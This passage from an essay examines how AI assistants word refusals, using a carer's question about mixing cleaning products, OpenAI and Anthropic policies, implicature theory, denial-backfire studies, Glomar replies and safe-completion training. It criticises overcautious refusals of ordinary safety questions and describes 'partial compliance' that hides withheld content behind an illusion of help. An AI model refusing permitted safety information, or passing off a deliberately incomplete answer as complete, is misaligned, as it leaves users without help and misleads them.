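Anthropic set out its more general position in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants Claude to think and act. When Claude declines, it should be open about declining, though it doesn't always have to give its reasons, and it must not pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it helps with, but Claude should still be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic also counts moralising when nobody asked, and assuming bad intent on thin evidence, among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

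Anthropic treats Claude differently from how Claude may treat the carer. It explains most of its rules in the constitution because it wants Claude to understand the reasoning and ideally agree with it. It also has a practical motive, since a model that understands a rule may apply it better in cases nobody foresaw. The carer doesn't have to apply the rule, but she still has to decide what the refusal meant.

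### Admitting a refusal without explaining it

The two companies' texts can be compared on whether the assistant must tell the user that it is withholding help, whether it must give a reason, and what it may assume about the user.

| Text | Disclose that it is withholding help? | Give a reason? | Assumptions about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes, in a sentence | No | Best intentions |
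| OpenAI, February 2025 | Yes, including any part left out | Optional, if it doesn't sound preachy | No calling the request harmful |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, briefly, unless the user has stated an illicit purpose | No bad intent without a basis |
| Claude 4 prompt, May 2025 | Yes, including any part left out | No | Legitimate purpose if the request is ambiguous |
| Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Yes | Optional | No bad intent on thin evidence |

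Both companies have consistently wanted users to know when they aren't getting help, but have changed their minds about whether models should give reasons. These positions are compatible because disclosure and reasons serve different purposes. Disclosure keeps the user from mistaking an incomplete answer for a complete one. "I can't tell you which products are dangerous to mix" is enough for that, and the carer can then read the labels. A reason helps her understand why the assistant refused, but she doesn't need one to know that it has refused.

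A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also want to keep its instructions private, and an honest explanation of a refusal could reveal them. The assistant can then admit that it isn't helping without explaining why.

In October 2025 OpenAI gave the two requirements different weights. The first was that the assistant should be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, with some exceptions for confidential information. This requirement had the highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model could override it. The request for a brief explanation was only a guideline, which the context of a conversation could override.

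But OpenAI's honesty rule may sometimes require a reason as well. It says the assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Suppose the assistant refused the carer because of a blanket rule about chemicals, but she believes it suspects her of planning a poisoning. Knowing the real reason would greatly change her understanding. OpenAI was probably thinking more of facts about the world than of the assistant's motives, but it also asks the assistant to be forthright about its own actions, especially those a reasonable user might find surprising.

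The texts agree that the assistant should not comment on the user's intentions without evidence. It seldom has much, because, as OpenAI points out in its 2026 account of the Spec, a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what she will do with an answer. This is a good reason for an assistant not to accuse anyone, and also to be careful with reassurance. If it can't tell whether the carer means harm, it can't honestly promise her that she doesn't, though it can still tell her that her question is sensible.

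### What users make of silence

The objections to giving reasons are mostly objections to moral reasons. An assistant that says "I have no reliable information about household chemicals" doesn't lecture the carer or suggest a crime to her, and she can dispute the reason only by showing that it is false. An assistant can therefore avoid most of the objections by choosing its reason carefully instead of giving none. The exception is when the only true reason is that the information is dangerous. Even then, the assistant can say that it follows a rule about such information without arguing for the rule or suggesting that the user would misuse the information.

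Refusing without an explanation has drawbacks too, since the carer will supply her own. OpenAI accepts a version of this point about politics. It tells its models that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda", because the refusal implicitly endorses the status quo. In its example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the assistant replies that this is beyond its current scope and suggests another subject. OpenAI rejects this reply, although it is short and polite and doesn't criticise the user. By the same reasoning, an unexplained refusal to answer a question about cleaning products can suggest disapproval.

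The user in the erotica example shows that a reassurance doesn't fill the gap either. The assistant has already told this user, quite sincerely in tone, that enjoying erotica with a spouse is perfectly okay. The next question is "then why won't you help me write it?" With the moral explanation ruled out, the refusal has become more puzzling. (The example is OpenAI's invention, so it shows what the company expects users to ask and not how often they do.)

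Explaining some refusals and not others creates a further problem, because a regular user who notices the pattern has some grounds for thinking that a bare refusal means suspicion. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rule, most users receive an explanation, while those who announce an illicit purpose receive a bare refusal. Suppose an assistant refuses 200 users, ten of whom have announced such a purpose. It gives all ten a bare refusal, and because models don't follow their guidelines perfectly, it also gives a bare refusal to 19 of the other 190. Of the 29 people who received a bare refusal, ten, or about a third, had announced an illicit purpose, compared with one in 20 of everyone the assistant refused.

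If the assistant gave all 200 the same short reply, the reply would carry no information about what the assistant thought of any of them. This is a better argument for brevity than the one about preaching, but it only works if the policy is uniform and users know that it is. The carer has seen only one refusal, so she would have to learn this from the developer, and a notice that the assistant never explains its refusals would itself be a sort of explanation.

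OpenAI has moved some of the explaining out of the conversation. It promises ChatGPT's users transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and provides this mainly by publishing the Spec. In its 2026 account it adds that fairness requires people to understand "how and why AI is treating them the way it is". But even with a published list of every possible reason, the carer has to work out which one applied to her. She might conclude that none did, because OpenAI also promises users easy access to safety-critical information, which surely includes which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The refusal was therefore probably a mistake, but she is unlikely to find this out if it gives no reason, since a mistaken refusal then looks the same as a deliberate one.

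A reason is therefore more useful when the refusal is more puzzling. Someone who asks for a graphic sex scene and hears that the assistant can't write explicit sexual content can guess why, and a paragraph on the company's policy would only delay the toned-down version. An explanation would help the carer more, because her question doesn't look like one an assistant would have to refuse, so she can't guess the reason.

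A compromise is to refuse briefly and explain if the user asks, as OpenAI's assistant does in the erotica example. This suits users who are confident enough to ask why, but asking is harder for someone who already suspects that her question was improper, since she risks hearing that it was. The carer may close the window without learning the reason.

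## The case that reassurance fails or confirms the suspicion

A developer who doesn't want the carer to close the window could have the assistant reassure her before she asks: "I can't help with that. This doesn't imply your request is wrong." The second sentence doesn't contradict the first, so it passes Grice's test. Sceptics think the reassurance may still leave her just as suspicious, or more so. They can cite a philosopher's example about a crowded train and experiments on how people react to denials.

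### A hint that survives its own denial

Matthew Weiner published this example in 2006, and Blome-Tillmann quotes it in his reply. Alice, who is obviously able-bodied, is sprawled across two seats while Sarah stands. Sarah says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room for someone else, which hints that Alice should move. Then she adds, "Not that you should make room, I'm just curious." Sarah is still pressing Alice to move, and more rudely than before, even though she seems to take the hint back.

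Sarah couldn't cancel the implicature by adding "I mean it" or "I'm not speaking ironically", because Alice would take that as more irony. Weiner thinks nothing Sarah could say in that carriage would work. He concludes that not every conversational implicature can be explicitly cancelled, and that Grice's test therefore doesn't help to show when one is present.

The carer's exchange is similar. The assistant does something that looks like disapproval and then says it doesn't disapprove. In both cases, the second remark doesn't change the facts that led to the inference. Sarah is still standing beside someone who is taking up two seats, and the assistant is still withholding what the carer asked for.

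But the carer, unlike Alice, probably doesn't hear irony. Alice can't take Sarah at her word because, as Weiner says, only a madwoman or a philosopher concerned with free will would really be curious about such a thing. *Infelicitous Cancellation* (Åkerman 2014) describes the sarcasm of Sarah's first remark as spilling over into her second. "I can't help with that" isn't sarcastic, so no sarcasm can spill over into the reassurance. The reassurance is also easy to believe, since an assistant may refuse an innocent question by mistake or because of a blanket rule. The carer may find it unhelpful, but she needn't take it as a joke at her expense.

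A badly chosen reason can bring the carer closer to Alice's position. Suppose the assistant says, "I can't help with that, because people use this information to poison others. This doesn't imply your request is wrong." The two sentences are consistent, but the first mentions poisoners, and the carer has to work to read it as not being about her. She can therefore doubt that the reassurance is sincere even if she hears no sarcasm.

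### What the replies to Weiner mean for a refusal

Blome-Tillmann accepts that Sarah can't cancel the hint on the train, and weakens the test to preserve it. In his version, an implicature only has to be explicitly cancellable in some context where it arises, which need not be the speaker's own. In his example, which comes from *Star Trek*, Alice is sprawling over several seats on a spaceship's recreation deck, unaware that Sarah and an engineer are testing a tractor beam meant to pin her there. Sarah asks the same question over the intercom, and Alice, baffled, asks why she should make room when nobody else wants to sit down. Sarah successfully cancels the implicature by apologising, saying she didn't mean to imply that Alice should move, and explaining about the beam.

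A refusal easily passes the weakened test. The suggestion of fault is cancellable in Blome-Tillmann's sense if one user somewhere would accept the reassurance, even if the carer is no more convinced than Alice was on the train. The details of the spaceship scene are more useful to a developer. Sarah withdraws the hint after Alice has questioned it, and she gives a reason that explains her strange question. An assistant that attaches "this doesn't imply your request is wrong" to a bare refusal gives no such reason, and it offers the reassurance before the user has questioned anything.

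Colonna Dahlman (2013), in *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable*, rejects the counterexample. She argues that implicating something is an intentional act, so cancelling it must also be an intentional act by the same speaker. Sarah never meant to take back her hint and used the form of a cancellation to reinforce it, so the train case doesn't show that a sincere attempt to cancel it would have failed.

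This helps a developer who sincerely wants to withdraw the suggestion, but the carer can't see the developer's intentions. The sentence on her screen would look the same if the company had added it to every refusal to reduce complaints. The requirement that the same speaker create and cancel the implicature is also a problem. A developer might put the reassurance on a help page, or a business might print it beneath the replies of a model that another company trained. Strictly speaking, the assistant wouldn't be cancelling its own implicature in either case. The carer might still find the notice comforting, which suggests that Colonna Dahlman's condition matters more for classifying implicatures than for calming people.

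Åkerman argues that a cancellation can succeed even though the result sounds wrong. In one of his examples, a woman is asked whether she is happy with her new job and answers "Yes and no", which implicates that she is happy with some parts of it and unhappy with others. If she adds that she doesn't mean to imply this, she cancels the implicature and is left with a contradiction. In another, one person predicts that Stephen King will win the Nobel Prize and a second replies, "Sure, and 2+2=5." The second speaker can withdraw the mockery by agreeing that King probably will win, but then apparently endorses the arithmetic too. In both cases, the original remark made sense only because of what it implicated.

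By the same reasoning, "I can't help with that, but there is nothing wrong with your question" may sound odd because the reassurance has worked. If the carer assumed the assistant refused because her question was improper, the assistant has now ruled out that explanation without offering another. This is milder than a contradiction, because an unexplained refusal is still intelligible, but she is left looking for another reason.

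Åkerman also notes the reverse mismatch, in which Sarah's second remark on the train is linguistically fine but the cancellation seems to fail. A developer therefore can't tell whether a reassurance works by checking whether it reads well.

### Why an unprompted denial invites suspicion

Zakkou (2018), in *The cancellability test for conversational implicatures*, reports that some philosophers who defend Grice against such examples still consider his test less informative than people had hoped. *Rehabilitating Austin, Reassessing Grice* (2018) makes a more basic objection, which applies directly to reassurance. A cancellation is itself an utterance with its own implicatures, and these can undermine the attempt to cancel. The paper concludes that so-called cancellations really resolve ambiguities, so they are useful only where there is an ambiguity.

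"I can't help with that" is ambiguous in roughly this way, since the carer can think of several reasons for it. But she can also reason about the reassurance as she did about the refusal. People generally say things because they are relevant, and nobody had said that her request was wrong, so she may wonder why the assistant brought it up. Perhaps many users feel accused when it refuses them and the developer has tried to prevent this, or perhaps something about her question did raise a doubt. The first explanation is true if the developer attaches the reassurance to every refusal, but someone who has seen only one refusal is more likely to think of the second.

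Newspaper readers face the same puzzle when a headline denies something they hadn't suspected. *Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks! Or Was She?* is a study of how headlines that affirm or deny something affect belief in it. Princess Diana died four years before the attacks, and few readers would have connected her with them. A headline that denies the connection makes them wonder who believes in it. Psychologists call it a boomerang effect when a denial increases belief in the thing denied.

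Questions can have a similar effect. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) reasoned that people who overhear a leading question use their knowledge of conversational rules to infer that the questioner had evidence for its premise, and then treat the question as evidence about the person being asked. If an interviewer asks the carer how often she loses her temper with clients, the other people in the room may think worse of her before she answers.

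Whether a denial seems strange depends on what the hearer already had in mind. Psychologists call a negation licensed if it counters something people already believe or readily think of, and unlicensed if it denies something new to them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a "big table which turned out to be not square", in a story that hasn't mentioned a table. The shape seems irrelevant, so readers may suppose the writer had some reason to think the table was square.

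"This doesn't imply your request is wrong" is relevant to a user who already feels accused, but not to one who assumed that the assistant lacked the information. A developer who adds it to every refusal sends it to both. Suppose an assistant refuses 100 people, of whom 40 think it disapproves of their request and 60 haven't considered the possibility. If the reassurance convinces half of the 40 but makes a third of the 60 suspect disapproval, 40 people will still suspect it afterwards, 20 of them because of the reassurance.

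An assistant could avoid some of this by approving of the question instead, since "That's a sensible thing to check" doesn't mention any fault.

### Experiments on innuendo, disclaimers and apologies

In 1981 Daniel Wegner and colleagues published experiments on whether a newspaper's denial can harm the person it clears. According to *There was not, they did not*, participants saw headlines about various people. Some headlines made an accusation, such as "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia", some turned it into a question, some denied it, and some were neutral. Participants had a worse impression of people named in the questions and denials than of those in the neutral headlines.

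Later accounts differ on the size of the effect. *There was not, they did not* suggests that questions and denials may do as much damage as an outright accusation. Kapferer, writing about denials of rumours, reports that innuendo was less persuasive than a direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when its source had little credibility. If the same holds for assistants, a clumsy reassurance may leave a bad impression even on a user who thinks chatbots are unreliable.

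Participants knew nothing about Bob Talbert except what they read, whereas the carer knows why she asked about cleaning products, so the assistant can't convince her that she is a poisoner by denying it. But she doesn't know what the assistant thinks of her, and she has little besides the refusal and the denial to judge by. Wegner's result is therefore much more relevant to "it suspects me" than to "I did something wrong".

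*There was not, they did not* is mainly about memory, and gives evidence that telling people something didn't exist may lead them to remember later that it did. It imagines a politician who announces that he didn't beat his wife, didn't cheat on her and doesn't abuse alcohol. Once the public forgets the negations, it will remember only the misdeeds, so he would do better to make no comment. The same reasoning would support giving the carer a bare refusal, except that the politician's silence gives the public nothing new to remember, whereas the assistant's refusal makes her wonder even without comment.

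The closest experimental evidence on unprompted reassurance is about courtroom testimony. Holtgraves and Grayer (1994) had people read a defendant's answers, and readers thought him more likely to be guilty when he denied things nobody had accused him of. The assistant's reassurance is also an unprompted denial. But the defendant is talking about his own conduct and has an obvious motive to lie. The assistant is denying that it has a low opinion of somebody else, and the carer may see less reason for it to lie about that.

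Disclaimers can backfire in a similar way. El-Alayli and colleagues (2008) studied openings such as "I don't mean to sound arrogant, but" and found that speakers who went on to say something arrogant seemed more arrogant for having used one. The disclaimer draws hearers' attention to the fault, so they notice it in the next remark. By analogy, an assistant that says "I'm not judging you, but I can't help with that" might seem more judgemental for saying so. The analogy is weaker if the refusal contains nothing judgemental. A plain statement that the assistant has no data on household chemicals is unlikely to confirm a user's fear of being judged, but a paragraph about safety might.

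Freedman and colleagues (2017) tested apologies in social rejections, such as turning down someone who wants to share a flat. People often apologize when they try to reject somebody kindly, but rejections with an apology tended to hurt more, and they pressured rejected people to express forgiveness they didn't feel. When the researchers staged face-to-face rejections, people who received an apology took more revenge, measured by how much hot sauce they gave the rejecter to eat.

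An apology doesn't deny anything, so the experiment is evidence about softening refusals in general. It is relevant to assistants because many of their refusals start with "Sorry". But being refused a fact about bleach is much less personal than being refused as a flatmate, and the carer is under no social pressure to forgive software. The experiment is a reason for developers to test whether an apology helps, but only weak evidence that it does harm.

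### When denials do not backfire

Prike and colleagues tested whether unprompted denials generally plant the ideas they deny, which would be a serious problem for fact-checkers. In three experiments with 1,156 people in all, they mostly found no such effect. In one of their invented news reports, a football club leaves its star winger, Yasuto Tanaka, out of an important match. Some readers learned that the team's chairman had said the exclusion was not due to a failed drug test, although nothing earlier in the report had mentioned drugs. The chairman offered no other cause.

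The carer is in much the same position as these readers. Something unwelcome has happened, and the people responsible deny one embarrassing explanation without giving another. Readers want an account of an event to include its cause, so they might accept the denied explanation if they have no better one.

In the first experiment, 276 people read four reports and answered open questions about them. Those who had seen only the denial did not refer to the denied cause significantly more often than those who had read nothing about a cause. The second experiment, with 604 people, used rating scales. When people answered straight away, an unprompted denial moderately reduced their reliance on the denied cause, compared with never having heard of it. After a week this benefit was gone, but the denial still hadn't increased their reliance on the cause.

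However, Prike and colleagues had chosen reports in which an initial group of readers didn't find the denial odd. After the first experiment, they also dropped the Tanaka report and one about a government deficit because they thought readers were most likely to doubt those denials. These were the only two reports for which references to the denied cause had risen, though the researchers didn't test whether the rise was more than chance. For the third experiment, they chose reports to make readers sceptical and found mixed evidence of backfiring. In earlier work by Autry and Duarte, a denial backfired with a single story, but the effect wasn't significant with a wider range of stories.

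This evidence counts against the claim that reassurance usually confirms the suspicion. A denial that people find natural and believable is probably harmless and may help for a while. Denials are risky when people have some reason to doubt them, as they easily could with an assistant's reassurance. The assistant is describing its own attitude, as the chairman was describing his own club's decision, and the carer can't check what it says. Its refusal also seems to be evidence against the reassurance.

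Sceptics have a stronger case for the more modest claim that reassurance often achieves little. Nyhan and Reifler (2021) tested responses to news of a politician's sudden resignation. Respondents who read innuendo linking the resignation to a scandal investigation viewed the politician less favourably than a control group did. Giving them another explanation for the resignation undid more of the damage than a denial did. A refusal, like a resignation, is an event that needs a cause, so giving another reason for the resignation corresponds to explaining a refusal, and denying that the politician is under investigation corresponds to reassurance.

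The carer's suspicion may be especially hard to remove because the assistant never stated what she suspects. In two experiments, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* compared reports that stated a false cause with reports that only implied one. Corrections helped in both cases, but in the first experiment they worked much less well when the cause was only implied. Readers have to do part of the reasoning themselves to infer an implied cause, as the carer did to reach her suspicion. A flat denial contradicts her conclusion but doesn't address the reasoning behind it.

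### Accepting a denial and still blaming the speaker

Even if the carer accepts that the assistant didn't mean to accuse her, she may still hold the accusation against it. *Communication and deniability* (Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on what happens after someone says "I didn't mean that". In one story, Thelma can't find Tommy, and he later tells her that he went to the laundry room. She takes him to mean that he was doing his washing, but learns from friends that he was with a new student, Sara. When she confronts him, he says he only meant that he was helping Sara with the machine. In some versions Tommy and Thelma are a couple, which gives him a motive to mislead her, and in others they are brother and sister.

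In the first experiment, 507 people said how much they would blame the speaker for misleading the listener. They blamed him more if he had a motive to mislead, but his denial made no significant difference. In the second, 752 people said what they thought he had meant. Those who read his denial were more inclined to accept the meaning he offered, whether or not he had a motive.

The laundry story favours denials because Tommy answers a direct challenge and supplies another meaning. An assistant would do the same if the carer asked, "Are you saying I shouldn't have asked?" and it replied, "No, I meant that I have no reliable information about these products." An unprompted reassurance answers no challenge and supplies no other meaning, so it may do less to change her interpretation. She may also still think that the assistant, or the company behind it, should have foreseen how the refusal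 would sound. Unlike Thelma, though, she hasn't caught anyone in an apparent lie, so she has less to blame them for.

Bonalumi and colleagues warn that their participants may have accepted the denials partly because it is hard to argue with people about their own intentions. They illustrate this with a scene from *The Wolf of Wall Street*, in which a stockbroker hints at offering an FBI agent a bribe, then denies it. The agent plainly doesn't believe him but lets the matter drop because the hint wouldn't stand up in court. The carer can't prove what the assistant meant either. If a developer asks her whether she accepts that the assistant wasn't accusing her, she may say yes for the same reason, yet be more reluctant to ask it about safety again.

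## The case for general rules and partial help in place of reassurance

A reassurance comes after the assistant has refused the carer, when she is already looking for an explanation. A fourth view is that the developer should leave her with less to explain, by making a rule that applies to everyone who asks or by training the assistant to answer as much of each question as it safely can.

### The reply that neither confirms nor denies

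US government agencies have long used general rules to keep their refusals from revealing anything. Under the Freedom of Information Act, people can ask a federal agency for its records, and an agency that withholds some of them cites a legal exemption. Citing an exemption ordinarily confirms that the records exist, as explained in *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from OGIS, the office that helps resolve disputes over such requests. This is a problem when the existence of the records is itself secret.

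In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer in a secret operation to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. Early in 1975 the press exposed the operation and reported that the CIA had tried to stop journalists from writing about it. A journalist, Harriet Ann Phillippi, asked for the CIA's records of those attempts. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny its involvement, because whether such records existed was itself classified. The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the appeal ruling in her case, compares this to refusing to show her a document stating whether the CIA has the records.

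The court sent the case back so that the CIA could explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible, before a judge relied on secret evidence. According to a later ruling in *Phillippi v. CIA*, the government then stopped refusing to confirm or deny, and in May 1977 it acknowledged the CIA's role.

People still call this kind of reply a Glomar response, and it works only if agencies also give it when they have nothing to hide. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) explains why, using requests for investigators' files on named people. Suppose an agency answers the first nine requests by saying that it has no records, and the tenth by refusing to confirm or deny. People can then tell that the tenth person has a file. To protect that person, the agency has to give the other nine requesters the same unhelpful answer.

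Agencies ordinarily don't search for the records before they send a Glomar response, OGIS notes, and a reply that someone writes without opening the files can't depend on what is in them. (The 1986 guidance did require a search in privacy cases, partly to check whether the person had died or the government had already acknowledged the investigation.)

The FBI (2025) uses the same method in a standard addendum to its replies. It tells people who request records about individuals that it can neither confirm nor deny that anyone is on a watch list. It adds that this is a standard response and that they shouldn't infer from it that such records do or don't exist. Like "this doesn't imply your request is wrong", the addition denies an inference. But the FBI also states the fact that makes the denial true, which is that everyone gets the same reply. Two requesters can check this by comparing their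 letters.

### A rule for everyone who asks

An assistant with a similar rule might tell the carer, "I decline all questions about mixing chemicals, whoever asks." If this is true, a poisoner would get the same reply, so the refusal is no evidence that the assistant suspects the carer. The rule cancels the implicature contextually, because it changes the situation in which she reads the refusal. The assistant also doesn't have to vouch for her intentions, just as the FBI never tells anyone that they are not on a watch list.

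This works only if the carer knows about the rule and believes it. The CIA lists on its website ten subjects on which it will neither confirm nor deny having records, but few people read an AI company's policies before they ask about bleach, so the assistant would do better to state the rule in the refusal itself. To test the rule, the carer could ask a colleague to type in the same question, which is a better check than she would have on a reassurance.

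Many assistants would fail that check. In an example from OpenAI, o3, one of its earlier models, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting firework material from a distance. One read like an engineering problem, and o3 answered it in full. The other began by asking how to light the material at a distance, and o3 replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse largely based on the intent a request implied. If a model like this refused the carer, she would have good reason to think it had inferred bad intent from her question, and "whoever asks" would be false.

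Users can also look for exceptions more easily than people who request government records. In *Shapiro v. FBI* (2016), the FBI argued against releasing its notes on how it had processed past requests, because a savvy requester might use them to spot the rare cases in which it had concealed a file. An assistant's users can gather similar evidence in an afternoon by rewording one question fifty times and comparing the answers.

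However, a consistent rule also denies an answer to many people when there is nothing to hide. The Department of Justice's *Implementing FOIA's Statutory Exclusion Provisions* discusses people who request records on themselves to find out whether they are under investigation. To hide the few real investigations, an agency would have to give all of these people a Glomar response, even though most of them are not under investigation. Congress instead let agencies treat three narrow categories of sensitive records as outside the Act. Agencies used these exclusions in fewer than 178 of the 631,424 requests they processed in the 2011 fiscal year, or at most about one in 3,500.

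The developer of an assistant faces the same trade-off. Nearly everyone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix wants to avoid an accident. The assistant could keep its refusals from implying anything bad about any of them only by withholding safety information from all of them. A narrower rule would withhold less information, but a refusal under it would imply more about the person refused. If the assistant says "I decline all questions about making toxic gas, whoever asks", the carer can infer that it has counted her question as one about making toxic gas.

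Even a broad rule clears only the person asking of suspicion, and can leave the subject seeming improper. The carer may accept that the assistant doesn't suspect her and still conclude that she has asked about something decent people leave alone. The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" now suggests a secret. The CIA joked about this in its first tweet, in 2014, writing that it could neither confirm nor deny that this was its first tweet.

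A more mundane description of the rule might help. The CIA's ten subjects include covert relationships, but also its budget and its employees' salaries, so being on the list doesn't imply that a subject is sinister. A developer could likewise have the assistant decline to give quantities or procedures for any hazardous reaction. That rule sounds like an ordinary precaution, and it doesn't cover the carer's question, because she only wants to know which bottles to keep apart.

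### Judging the answer instead of the request

In August 2025, OpenAI adopted an approach for GPT-5 called safe-completion training, which is close to a rule about what an answer may contain. Its earlier models had learned to sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse. OpenAI considered this brittle, particularly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The new training is based instead on the safety of the model's output.

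The training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a request and the written safety policy for that category of request, then records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model removes the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the request alone. These examples teach it to choose among a direct answer, a safe completion that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives.

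In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and receives a reward for each one:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe answer to part of the question might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. Useful alternatives and clear, well-reasoned refusals also count as helpful, so the model earns more reward by explaining itself when it can't answer.

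The carer would probably never need reassurance from a model trained this way, because a list of products to keep apart is both a safe and a complete answer to her question. OpenAI still wants the model to refuse users who announce a harmful purpose, even if it would give other people the same information, but those users can tell why they were refused.

OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, and also GPT-5 with o3. In the controlled comparison, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. On malicious prompts, it raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain follows from the scale, on which hard refusals got the lowest score and answers got credit for the safety advice and alternatives that the new training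 encourages.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, agreed with the automatic grading. They compared the two controlled models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour, and found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the other model's. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. Of its unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests, so their preferences don't show whether the person who asked would have felt accused.

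### Later tests of safe completion

Other researchers have found safe completion hard to achieve. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that interpret images as well as text, found it in only a few models. The GPT-5 family had the highest average rate, at 7.9%.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set presented one task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose, and included several rewordings of the ambiguous version. On average, models answered every wording of the ambiguous prompt safely in 53% of the sets. In another 25%, they answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. So judging answers instead of requests hasn't made models consistent, and small changes in how the carer words a question could still change what she is told.

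The same researchers also found that 58% of models' high-level answers to ambiguous prompts were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. General answers can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. When models replaced the request with a safer task and answered that concretely, only 19% of the answers were unsafe. The models chose how to respond, so they may have given high-level answers to the riskier prompts, and another model did the grading. Still, a developer can't assume that removing the details makes an answer safe.

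Suppose a user asks which two products under a sink would react most violently. A high-level answer might describe the types of chemicals that react. An answer that helps with a safer task might explain how to store and use the products so that none of them react. The second answer is better for most people who would ask, but it addresses a question the user didn't ask, and she may not notice.

### Help that hides a refusal

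That possibility is the main objection to partial help. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never states a refusal, which creates "an illusion of compliance". Participants preferred it to every other kind of refusal, but they may have done so because the illusion worked. Li and colleagues distinguish explicit non-compliance, which contains a phrase such as "I can't", from implicit non-compliance, which the user may have to infer from the reply as a whole. A user who doesn't infer it can't take offence, because she doesn't know that the assistant has withheld anything.

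Such a reply could hurt the carer. Suppose the assistant tells her to keep bleach away from ammonia, deliberately leaves out acidic products such as descaler, and says nothing more. By Grice's maxim of Quantity, she will expect a list of dangerous combinations to be as complete as she needs. She may therefore conclude that the other combinations are safe and use descaler on a sink that still has bleach in it. A bare refusal would have offended her, but she would have checked the labels.

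Adding "There are other dangerous combinations, so check each label" would cancel the suggestion that the list is complete. Unlike a reassurance, it would also give her information about the bottles and something to do.

American agencies have had a similar argument about concealment. From 1987, guidelines issued by Attorney General Edwin Meese allowed an agency whose only relevant records fell under one of the secret exclusions to tell the requester that it had no responsive records. A later proposal would have had agencies respond as if the excluded records did not exist, in the same words as any other reply. emptywheel's *DOJ admits it has been lying for 24 years journalists applaud* (2011), a blog post, calls the practice lying in its title. Nobody who received such a reply would have felt suspected, and this was intended, since the requester might be a criminal trying to find out about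 an investigation.

The Department of Justice then changed its guidance. Agencies that hold criminal law enforcement records must now include in every reply a notice that the law excludes some records and that the reply covers only the rest. The notice also states that everyone receives it and that it doesn't indicate whether excluded records exist. Requesters learn that an answer may be incomplete, but the notice doesn't reveal any particular investigation because it goes out with every reply.

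An assistant could add a notice like this to every answer about chemicals, but it can usually be more specific. An agency can't say what it has left out if the existence of the records is secret. But it is public knowledge that some cleaning products react dangerously, so an assistant reveals little by saying that it has omitted the quantities. Agencies are also more specific when they can be. OGIS describes "split" replies, in which an agency reports what it found in its open files and neither confirms nor denies that it has anything in the classified ones.

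### Labelling what is missing

Developers can train models to label partial help as partial, as OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to do. When asked the engineering version of the firework question, GPT-5 began by saying that it couldn't help with detailed instructions, and listed what it was leaving out, including currents and battery types. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for steering models towards explanations and constructive alternatives while keeping the refusal clear. Some earlier methods replaced the refusal with other safe content.

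A label brings back some of the original problem because it is a small refusal, and the user can ask what it implies. GPT-5 wrote that such guidance "could enable harmful or unsafe use", which someone planning a licensed display might take personally. But that user also gets several useful suggestions, evidently written on the assumption that the project is legitimate. Partial help therefore shows some of the goodwill that a reassurance after a bare refusal would only assert.

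The label should also match what the user asked for. The carer wanted to know which products to keep apart, so the assistant can tell her, "Keep bleach away from ammonia and from acidic products such as descaler. Other combinations are also dangerous, so check both labels before you use two products together." The assistant has no reason to add that it won't explain how to make toxic gas, because she didn't ask.

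If another user asks the assistant which combination gives off the most gas, and how much of each product it takes, the assistant should give the same safety advice and say what it is leaving out: "I don't give quantities or rank combinations by how much gas they produce, whoever asks." The general rule covers only the part that the assistant withholds, so the carer loses nothing. The second user may still guess, correctly, that the assistant considers the question dangerous.

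## Whether taking back a suggestion also removes the belief

Some users will still get puzzling refusals despite general rules and partial answers, so it matters what a reassurance does for them. This is the first point on which the four views disagree, partly because a cancellation can succeed in three ways. The added words may be consistent with what the speaker said. They may release the speaker from a commitment, so that others can no longer hold him to the suggestion. Or they may change what the hearer believes.

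A speaker can deny having suggested something without removing the hearer's belief that they did. *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!* (Mazzarella, 2021) borrows an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker. A driver who is about to get a ticket wonders aloud whether there might be some way to take care of it there. If the officer is honest and challenges him, he can deny that he was offering a bribe. The denial doesn't contradict his remark, and the officer would struggle to prove a charge, but she may still be sure that he offered her money.

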